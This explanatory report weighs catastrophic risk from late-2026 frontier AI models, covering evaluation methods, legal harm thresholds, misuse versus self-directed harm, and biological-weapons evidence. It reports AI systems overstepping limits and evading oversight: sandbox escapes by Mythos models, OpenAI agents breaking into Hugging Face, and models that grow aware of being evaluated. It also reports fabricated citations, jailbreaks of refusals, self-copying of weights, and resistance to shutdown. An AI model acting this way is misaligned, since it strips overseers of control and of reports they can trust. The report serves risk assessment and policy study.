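# Whether current frontier AI models pose catastrophic risk, and what dangerous-capability evaluations imply for when to pause development

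## What is being judged, and the terms it needs

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as planning a cyberattack or helping a novice make a pathogen. Developers run them on each new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Government institutes and independent organisations run others. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, with what safeguards, and lately whether to continue training it.

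Dangerous-capability evaluation is a young practice. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane, Sebastian Farquhar, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and test separately whether a model is inclined to use them. Two months later *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) used "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, which made possible danger part of the term's meaning.

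### The decision and the models it concerns

The decision is whether a company, a government or the whole field should respond to the evaluation results for the models of December 2026 by stopping work to make AI more capable, and which part of that work to stop. A company can suspend its own work immediately, but it would fall behind its rivals. A government can require every company in its jurisdiction to stop, including those that don't believe the danger is real. Stopping the whole field would take several governments acting together.

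A wider stop seems to need more evidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in January that much more significant action might well become necessary, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed then, and enough detail about the danger to write rules that could address it. He argued that regulation often backfires in fast-changing fields and coerces people who doubt the risk and may turn out to be right. His condition suits dangers that grow visibly better than it suits a danger whose first unmistakable evidence would be the disaster itself. In that case, a great deal depends on whether anyone could recover from the disaster.

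Models from three companies make up the public frontier in December 2026. OpenAI's is GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. That rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic has Claude Opus 5.5 and, since 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on almost every benchmark but still recommends Opus for everyday work, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels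 like working with another staff-level engineer’*. Google has the Gemini 4 line. It announced the first model, Argon, on 30 September with restricted access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026).

The companies also have models that the public cannot use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an agreement under which the evaluation company Apollo Research will examine selected OpenAI models, including some unreleased ones. Apart from a few such evaluators, outsiders cannot measure how far the strongest internal models are ahead of the public ones, so judgements based on published results may concern models that are no longer the most capable.

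### How large a harm counts

In this report, catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named existential risk and gave it its first careful treatment in a 2002 paper. He concluded that trial and error, the usual way of learning to handle a technology, is useless for existential risks because humanity could not recover from the first error.

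How large is "very large"? Legislators and companies have given very different answers.

| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version (December 2025) | 100 or more deaths | $1 billion in damages |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
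| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

Legislators negotiated the number of people in the Californian law. It was more than 100 in an early committee analysis from the California State Assembly, and legislators had halved it by the time of a later Assembly analysis. New York made the same change. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) records the higher figure, and the amending bill from the New York State Senate replaces it with the lower one. The two states now share one definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

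That definition also requires the harm to come from a single incident and a frontier model to contribute to it materially in one of three ways. The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The statutes therefore cover both misuse risk, where people use a model to cause harm they intend, and self-directed risk, where a model causes harm by pursuing ends its developers and users did not give it or would not accept. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also excludes risk from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere. This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift, evaluators' term for how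 much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they already have.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold than California does. If the framework's "thousands" of people means at least two thousand, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least two hundred billion, OpenAI's threshold is forty times California's for people harmed and two hundred times for financial damage. NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. If a frontier model caused the same damage without human oversight, the event would almost certainly count as a catastrophe under California's definition but fall well short of what OpenAI calls severe harm.

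OpenAI's documents do not share one definition of catastrophic risk either. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, warns that the Preparedness Framework may define it differently. The 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, counted existential risk as part of catastrophic risk. The figures may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

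The statutory definition has no upper tier, so an incident that injures 51 people and human extinction fall in the same class. It also sets no probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A claim that a model "poses catastrophic risk" therefore means little until the person making it states how much harm they mean and how likely it is.

### Four kinds of test

In a knowledge test, evaluators give the model questions with known answers. The WMDP benchmark, which Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2024, has more than three thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Such tests are cheap, and evaluators can repeat them on every new model. A high score shows that the model has the information, but not whether anyone could act on it in a laboratory.

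In an agent task, evaluators give the model a goal and tools, such as a command line, then let it work through many steps by itself. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, for example, measures how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities a model can find again, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The results are evidence of what a model can do as well as what it knows, though some of the published flaws could have been in its training data.

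In a controlled uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and then grade both groups. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 biologists and biology students answered questions about making a biological threat, half with only the internet and half with GPT-4 as well. The gains from GPT-4 were small and not statistically significant. Uplift trials are the only tests that directly measure what the model adds to the tools people already have, but they are slow, and the model is often obsolete by the time the results are out.

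In expert red-teaming, specialists look for dangerous behaviour however they choose. In 2023 Anthropic reported more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts who probed its model for harmful biological information. An expert can notice a danger that no question-writer thought of, but the result is a judgement that another expert might not share. Red-teaming can also test safeguards. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack the systems meant to keep its models off the live internet.

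All four depend on elicitation, which is the use of tools, prompts and training to bring out the most a model can do. If a model fails, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators did not bring it out, and they cannot tell which from the score alone.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The tests above mostly measure capability. Tendency is how often a model does something of its own accord when it has the chance, and one can rise while the other falls. Mozilla, which uses Anthropic's latest models to find flaws in the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 was also much less prone to break out of a sandbox, a sealed computing environment for tests. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used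 credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

These figures are Anthropic's own and come from an artificial set-up, so 3.1% is not an estimate of how often the model would break out in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic admits makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines measurements of tendency more than measurements of capability. Finding a software flaw during a test shows that a model can find it, but a model that stays inside its sandbox during a test might not do so when it takes the situation to be real.

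Whether capability or tendency matters more depends on the route to harm. In misuse, the human supplies the intention, so the model's capability and the attacker's access to it matter most. For harm a model causes on its own initiative, it needs both the capability and the tendency. Access to the same model can differ widely. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, while a Mythos user faces fewer such barriers. An evaluation with safeguards off therefore measures what someone could get by defeating or bypassing them, and overstates what an ordinary customer can get.

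The state laws make a similar distinction. Under the New York State Senate bill, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to report deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

### What one can stop

The lightest measure is a release hold, which keeps a finished model from some or all users while development continues. OpenAI has done this with GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic does it in part by limiting access to Mythos. A hold keeps outside attackers from using the model unless someone steals it. The company can lift the hold at any time, but a release is harder to undo, and releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is permanent.

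A hold does not restrict internal use. OpenAI treats internal use as a separate stage between research and public release, in which employees use a model for practical work. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that staff can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal infrastructure at that stage. Under both state laws, a model that only employees use does not count as deployed, but large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and generally send the state a summary every three months. Suspending internal use would protect against a model that attacks its own developer's systems, but it would also take away a tool that the developer's engineers rely on.

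A training pause temporarily stops or postpones the making of new models. It can apply to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, or to reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Two companies paused training this autumn. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an incident on 20 September. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

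OpenAI's rules already distinguish between release and training. Its Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which specified safeguards become compulsory. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model. At "Critical", the level Astra has now reached for cybersecurity, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

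Developers can also hold back one ability while improving others. While training Fable 5.2, Anthropic limited its gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. Anthropic says the model is roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related abilities, such as coding, did not suffer. So far only Anthropic vouches for this, but if it is right, a stop could cover some abilities while work on others continues.

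A halt would stop all work that makes frontier models more capable, at one company or at all of them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That group is small, but a worldwide halt would also have to include Chinese developers. OpenAI prefers pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the companies together with government intervention. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed adjustable limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level.

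OpenAI's main candidate for measuring such a limit is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch. The proposal also does not settle how to enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

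## Telling misuse apart from an AI system's own actions

Whether any of these measures would help depends on whether people use a model to do harm or the model does harm by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Its forerunner, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), used the same categories and noted that experts disagreed about how plausible loss of control was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate.

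Either kind of disaster requires several things to go wrong together.

### How an attacker succeeds with a model's help

Misuse starts with someone who wants to do great harm, and few such people are able to. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have orchestrated the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. He fears that a capable enough model would give a virologist's skill to a disturbed loner who lacks a virologist's reasons for restraint.

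The attacker then needs access to a model. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Amodei concedes that users can "jailbreak" any model, or get around its refusals. Anthropic therefore runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output about biological weapons. On some models, the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. When Amodei wrote, nothing required companies to keep paying for them, and an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough.

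Access to a model is of little use to attackers unless it helps with the steps where they usually fail. A textbook explanation probably wouldn't help, because a determined person could find one anyway. Amodei is more worried about a model helping someone for weeks or months and diagnosing each failed step, much as technical support guides a customer through a repair. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a similar concern from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose April statement warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

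An attacker must still physically obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result, all without alerting the police. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own fears is that few people would bother, because an attack takes months, may well infect the attacker and cannot easily be aimed at particular victims. He would bet that an attack won't follow immediately once one becomes widely possible. But he calls this flimsy protection, since it fails if even one person has the motive.

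Finally, society's defences have to fail. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene synthesis companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Once an attacker releases a contagious agent, it spreads by itself, while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for whole populations.

Any one attacker may have only a tiny chance of succeeding, but many people can use the same model. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As an illustration, if 100 people each make one attempt in a year with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the yearly risk of a successful attack is about 9.5%. A model that doubled each person's chance would raise that risk to about 18%. Modest uplift therefore adds far more risk when there are many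 attackers than when there are almost none, and no evaluation of a model can count them.

### How a model could do harm by itself

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the most explicit account of harm that no human intends. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

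| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make plans, and that model what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
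| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers highly unstable, and using low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%. The breakdown into premises is more useful than the total because it shows where people who reach very different conclusions disagree.

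Everyone agrees that the system must be capable enough for its misbehaviour to matter. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans, but it is not capable enough in this sense because it models only the Go board.

The system must also have goals that conflict with human ones. The classic argument for expecting this is instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system good at pursuing goals will tend to seek them. Amodei rejects the claim that this makes disaster inevitable. He says the claim assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. He still considers the danger real, because training could go wrong in stranger ways. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines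 of science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat every other player.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so cannot reliably choose what the systems end up pursuing. They expect that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at almost every mental task, it will kill everyone.

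Amodei's evidence comes from models that people can still test and correct, and it may not apply to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is about systems more powerful than any company has released. Their argument is a reason not to build those systems, but even if they are entirely right, it does not follow that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2 could kill everyone.

A dangerous system would also need an opportunity to act. Carlsmith illustrates why people might provide one by imagining a species of chimpanzee, engineered to be cleverer than humans and kept in a laboratory, that will design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, or once a rival had started using such chimpanzees, somebody would give them real influence.

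The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this would happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world, and they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Auditing, monitoring and limited permissions could then keep people in control even of systems with flawed goals. Slow adoption seems a reasonable forecast for hospitals and power stations, but less so for AI companies, since OpenAI's staff can already give unreleased models access to the company's code and internal infrastructure.

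Oversight then has to fail. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which developers catch weaker systems lying or breaking out of confinement, and he thinks these would trigger recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. But a developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. A system that is better at predicting which attempts would fail will also make fewer of them. A fall in observed misbehaviour, such as the drop in sandbox-breaking between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, could therefore mean either that the system is less inclined to misbehave or that it is better at predicting when it would be caught.

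Lastly, people must be unable to undo the result. People can switch off a system that runs only in its developer's data centre, but one that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world might be very hard to eradicate.

### Which tests bear on which link

| Link | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| **Misuse** | |
| Someone intends large-scale harm | No test of a model; crime and intelligence records, companies' reports of abuse |
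| That person has access to a capable model | Red-teaming of refusals and classifiers; tests of the security around the model's parameters |
| The model helps at the steps that defeat most attackers | Knowledge tests as a first screen; controlled uplift trials |
| The attacker succeeds at the steps AI cannot do | Trials in which novices do real but harmless laboratory work; histories of past attacks |
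| Society's defences fail | No test of a model; trial orders to gene synthesis companies, outbreak exercises, drills for cyberattacks |
| **Self-directed harm** | |
| The model is capable enough | Agent tasks, including long ones and ones in AI research |
| Its ends conflict with human ones | Tests of tendency; interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings |
| It has an opportunity to act | Audits of the permissions and tools that developers and users give it |
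| Oversight fails | Trials in which a model tries to get past monitoring; checks for evaluation awareness |
| Nobody can reverse the result | Shutdown and recovery drills for small failures; only argument for the largest |

Evaluators have good tools for only some of these links. They can give a model a thousand programming tasks, but they cannot test whether humanity would recover from losing control. It helps a little to break the argument into smaller claims, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) did with Carlsmith's premises. One of its claims is that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or deployment. Developers can look for that directly, and Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests.

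### Whether the route determines the scale

People often describe misuse as a civilisation-scale danger and harm from an AI system's own actions as an existential one. Carlsmith gives the best reason for this distinction, which is that a misaligned system with enough strategic ability could plan against the people trying to contain it, so survivors might never get the chance to rebuild. Most technological disasters do passive damage. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not react to the cleanup. A pathogen comes closer to a misaligned system because it replicates, but it cannot plan.

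Amodei uses similar language for misuse and for an AI system's own actions. He says powerful AI in general raises "civilizational concerns," whoever or whatever directs it. He also calls it an "existential imperative" to keep the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead in AI, although the danger there would be humans misusing it.

An engineered pandemic could be existential, but only if it were far worse than anything in recorded history. Amodei expects that a major biological attack could kill millions or more, which would be a catastrophe, but most of humanity would survive it. His example of something worse is mirror life, organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in all known life. Existing enzymes might be unable to break such organisms down, so they could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. In 2024 a group of scientists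 judged that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks only models far more capable than those of January 2026 could speed this up.

Misuse might also lead to an existential catastrophe even if no single attack would cause one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, an abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, AI-driven botnets attack power grids, small laboratories engineer pathogens, fabricated media make public debate nearly impossible, and mass unemployment and surveillance add to the strain. This is a thought experiment, and she gives no probability for it. Societies have recovered from terrible combinations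 of war, plague and famine, so the claim that this collapse would be permanent needs more support. The scenario does reveal a gap in the California and New York definitions, which count only harm from a single incident.

Harm from a model's own actions need not be permanent. Carlsmith expects that people might contain and correct failures that had already done serious damage, such as systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure. He gives a 13.5% chance of power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion in damage, roughly six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. In 60% of those cases, or about 8% overall, it stops short of disempowering nearly everyone, which leaves about a 5% chance that it goes that far. Some outcomes within the 8% could still be grim, because Carlsmith allows that people might end up sharing power with systems they cannot remove. Even so, the judgement that a model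 could cause a catastrophe by itself is a weaker claim than the judgement that it could end human control.

### Cases that mix the two

A small group that seized power with AI would be misusing it, yet the result could last as long as a takeover by the AI itself. Amodei thinks this deserves more worry than terrorism. Dictators today need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some will refuse to do the worst things. Armed drones and automated surveillance could remove that limit. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also lists democratic governments, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. He runs an American company with Chinese competitors, which could bias his ranking, though he includes companies like his own.

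The ordinary defences against misuse are weak here, because the people who would misuse the model may own it or have authority over those who do. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would arguably be existential under the definition given earlier, since nearly everyone would lose control of the future and never regain it. Carlsmith's estimate excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong humans, so even if his figure were exact, it would understate the total existential risk from AI.

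The theft of a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, also combines misuse with risks from the model's own actions. It is a misuse problem at first, because a thief could train away the model's refusals and run it without the classifiers. But the developer also could not monitor the stolen copy or switch it off, which would remove two protections against any dangerous tendencies the model had of its own. A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would create much the same situation without a thief. Strong security around the weights protects against both theft and self-copying.

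The third case is an agent that overreaches while pursuing a task someone gave it. Kasirzadeh recalls an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build the computers it needs. Real cases are much smaller, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. This case belongs with self-directed harm because the agent adopts intermediate goals, such as getting into someone else's computers, that its developers and users would not accept. It can look like a badly worded instruction because the final goal comes from a human.

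How dangerous such an agent is depends largely on what it does when someone tries to stop it. Carlsmith argues that a system that does not try to gain or keep power can do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and people can shut it down once they notice the harm. An agent that treated shutdown as an obstacle to its task would be much harder to contain. Vetting users would not prevent either failure, since the person who set the task meant no harm.

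## Reading the evidence on biological and chemical weapons

Tests of how much a model can help with biological and chemical weapons range from quizzes to experiments with people in a laboratory. The results are more informative the closer the test is to the physical work. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes examples of most methods except laboratory experiments. For many of its weapons tests, the company used an early version of the model without its usual refusals.

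### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test measures virology knowledge that is relevant to risk, but not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Images are essential to 172 of the questions, so a text-only score covers only the other 107 and cannot be compared with a score on the full test.

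Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 56% on a test where expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Those virologists can presumably still grow viruses, so the score must be a loose guide to success in the lab. The expert average is also no longer useful as a warning threshold, because three older models, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, scored between 47% and 57%.

A similar quiz, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. A model answers every question, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the human reference score comes from experts who each answered only a subset.

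Knowledge tests are most informative when a model fails them. A model that can't explain why a cell culture died is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through growing one, provided the evaluators elicited its full capabilities.

### Planning and design tasks

Two long virology tasks in the Mythos 5 card test planning by asking the model for a complete design for acquiring a pathogen, which Anthropic scores against a rubric. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 out of 1 on the first task and 0.91 on the second. Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On the first task, Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that it had written shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn marks, and does not believe that the newer model is less capable. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the score depends partly on how much a model writes. A high score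 also does not show that the plan would work.

In another test, models must design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene synthesis companies and still assemble as intended. Mythos 5 produced viable designs for two of ten pathogens on at least one screening method. The lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires viable designs for all ten.

Two tests from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics are more convincing, because Dyno scores the answers against biological data that it has never published, so a model cannot have memorised the data. In one, the model studies measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the scores of others and designs new ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5 beat at least three quarters of them at design and nine tenths at prediction.

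In the other test, the model predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Mythos 5 did best of the models tested. Its performance also held steady when Anthropic supplied misleading training data that had made earlier models worse, which suggests better scientific judgement. Anthropic calls both tests early indicators of an ability that is necessary but far from sufficient for designing new agents.

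### Expert judgement

Biologists who red-teamed Mythos 5 described it as a force multiplier for expert research, and two of them rated it at least as useful as a knowledgeable specialist. They also found that it chose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, made up citations and data, and underestimated how laboratory failures add up. It often carried out requests even after identifying flaws in them. Chemists rated its help somewhat higher than the biologists did, although they had to check its arithmetic by hand.

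Some of the exercises in the Anthropic card came closer to experiments. Seven chemists with doctorates worked on a novel chemical agent with the model, and three worked with only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, but the trial had only ten participants, none of them novices. In biology, five teams of three developed scenarios for a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

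Anthropic's strongest result came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

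Anthropic concludes that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is possible, but if every finishing order for the six teams had been equally likely, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. Also, no group worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been. The estimate of time saved is more persuasive, though it too is an opinion.

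### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about beginners comes from studies in which they do the physical work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Participants received goals but no instructions,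 and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The five tasks imitated reverse genetics, in which someone makes a virus from its known genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three as the main measure.

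Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so on this measure alone, the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

There were some signs that AI helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider, and significant, among people who attended almost every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them.

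Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical reverse-genetics task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. The estimate is also for one task, and multiplying it across several tasks requires further assumptions.

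### Why the trial settles so little

A null result is reassuring only if the trial would probably have detected a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. But at the success rate the internet group actually achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

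The pooled estimate counts against the most alarming claims about the models of that time. If those models had made untrained people three or four times as likely to succeed at each task, the interval's upper bound would probably have been higher than 2.62. But those models are now old. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems may come with better tools and people are learning to use them better. A new trial with this year's models would be much more informative than reanalysing this one.

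The researchers made success easier than it would be for an attacker by providing the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and not requiring anyone to join the steps into one project. But the participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and had no reason to care as much as an attacker would, which made success harder. They were all novices, so the trial did not measure how much AI helps someone who already knows how to run the equipment.

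The internet group's result is also somewhat worrying, because five beginners completed the core sequence without AI. They made a harmless virus from supplied materials, which is far from making a weapon, but their success shows that inexperience alone did not stop everyone from completing these steps.

### Thresholds for known and new weapons

Companies have to make decisions before such questions are settled, and they use capability thresholds to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus around uplift to non-experts. The Forum is an industry body and was one of the two funders of the novice trial, though the funders had no authority over its design.

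Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons, so that a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one.

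Anthropic has changed the wording of CB-2 and describes the change as a clarification. The threshold used to focus on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a website that tracks company policies. The new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist.

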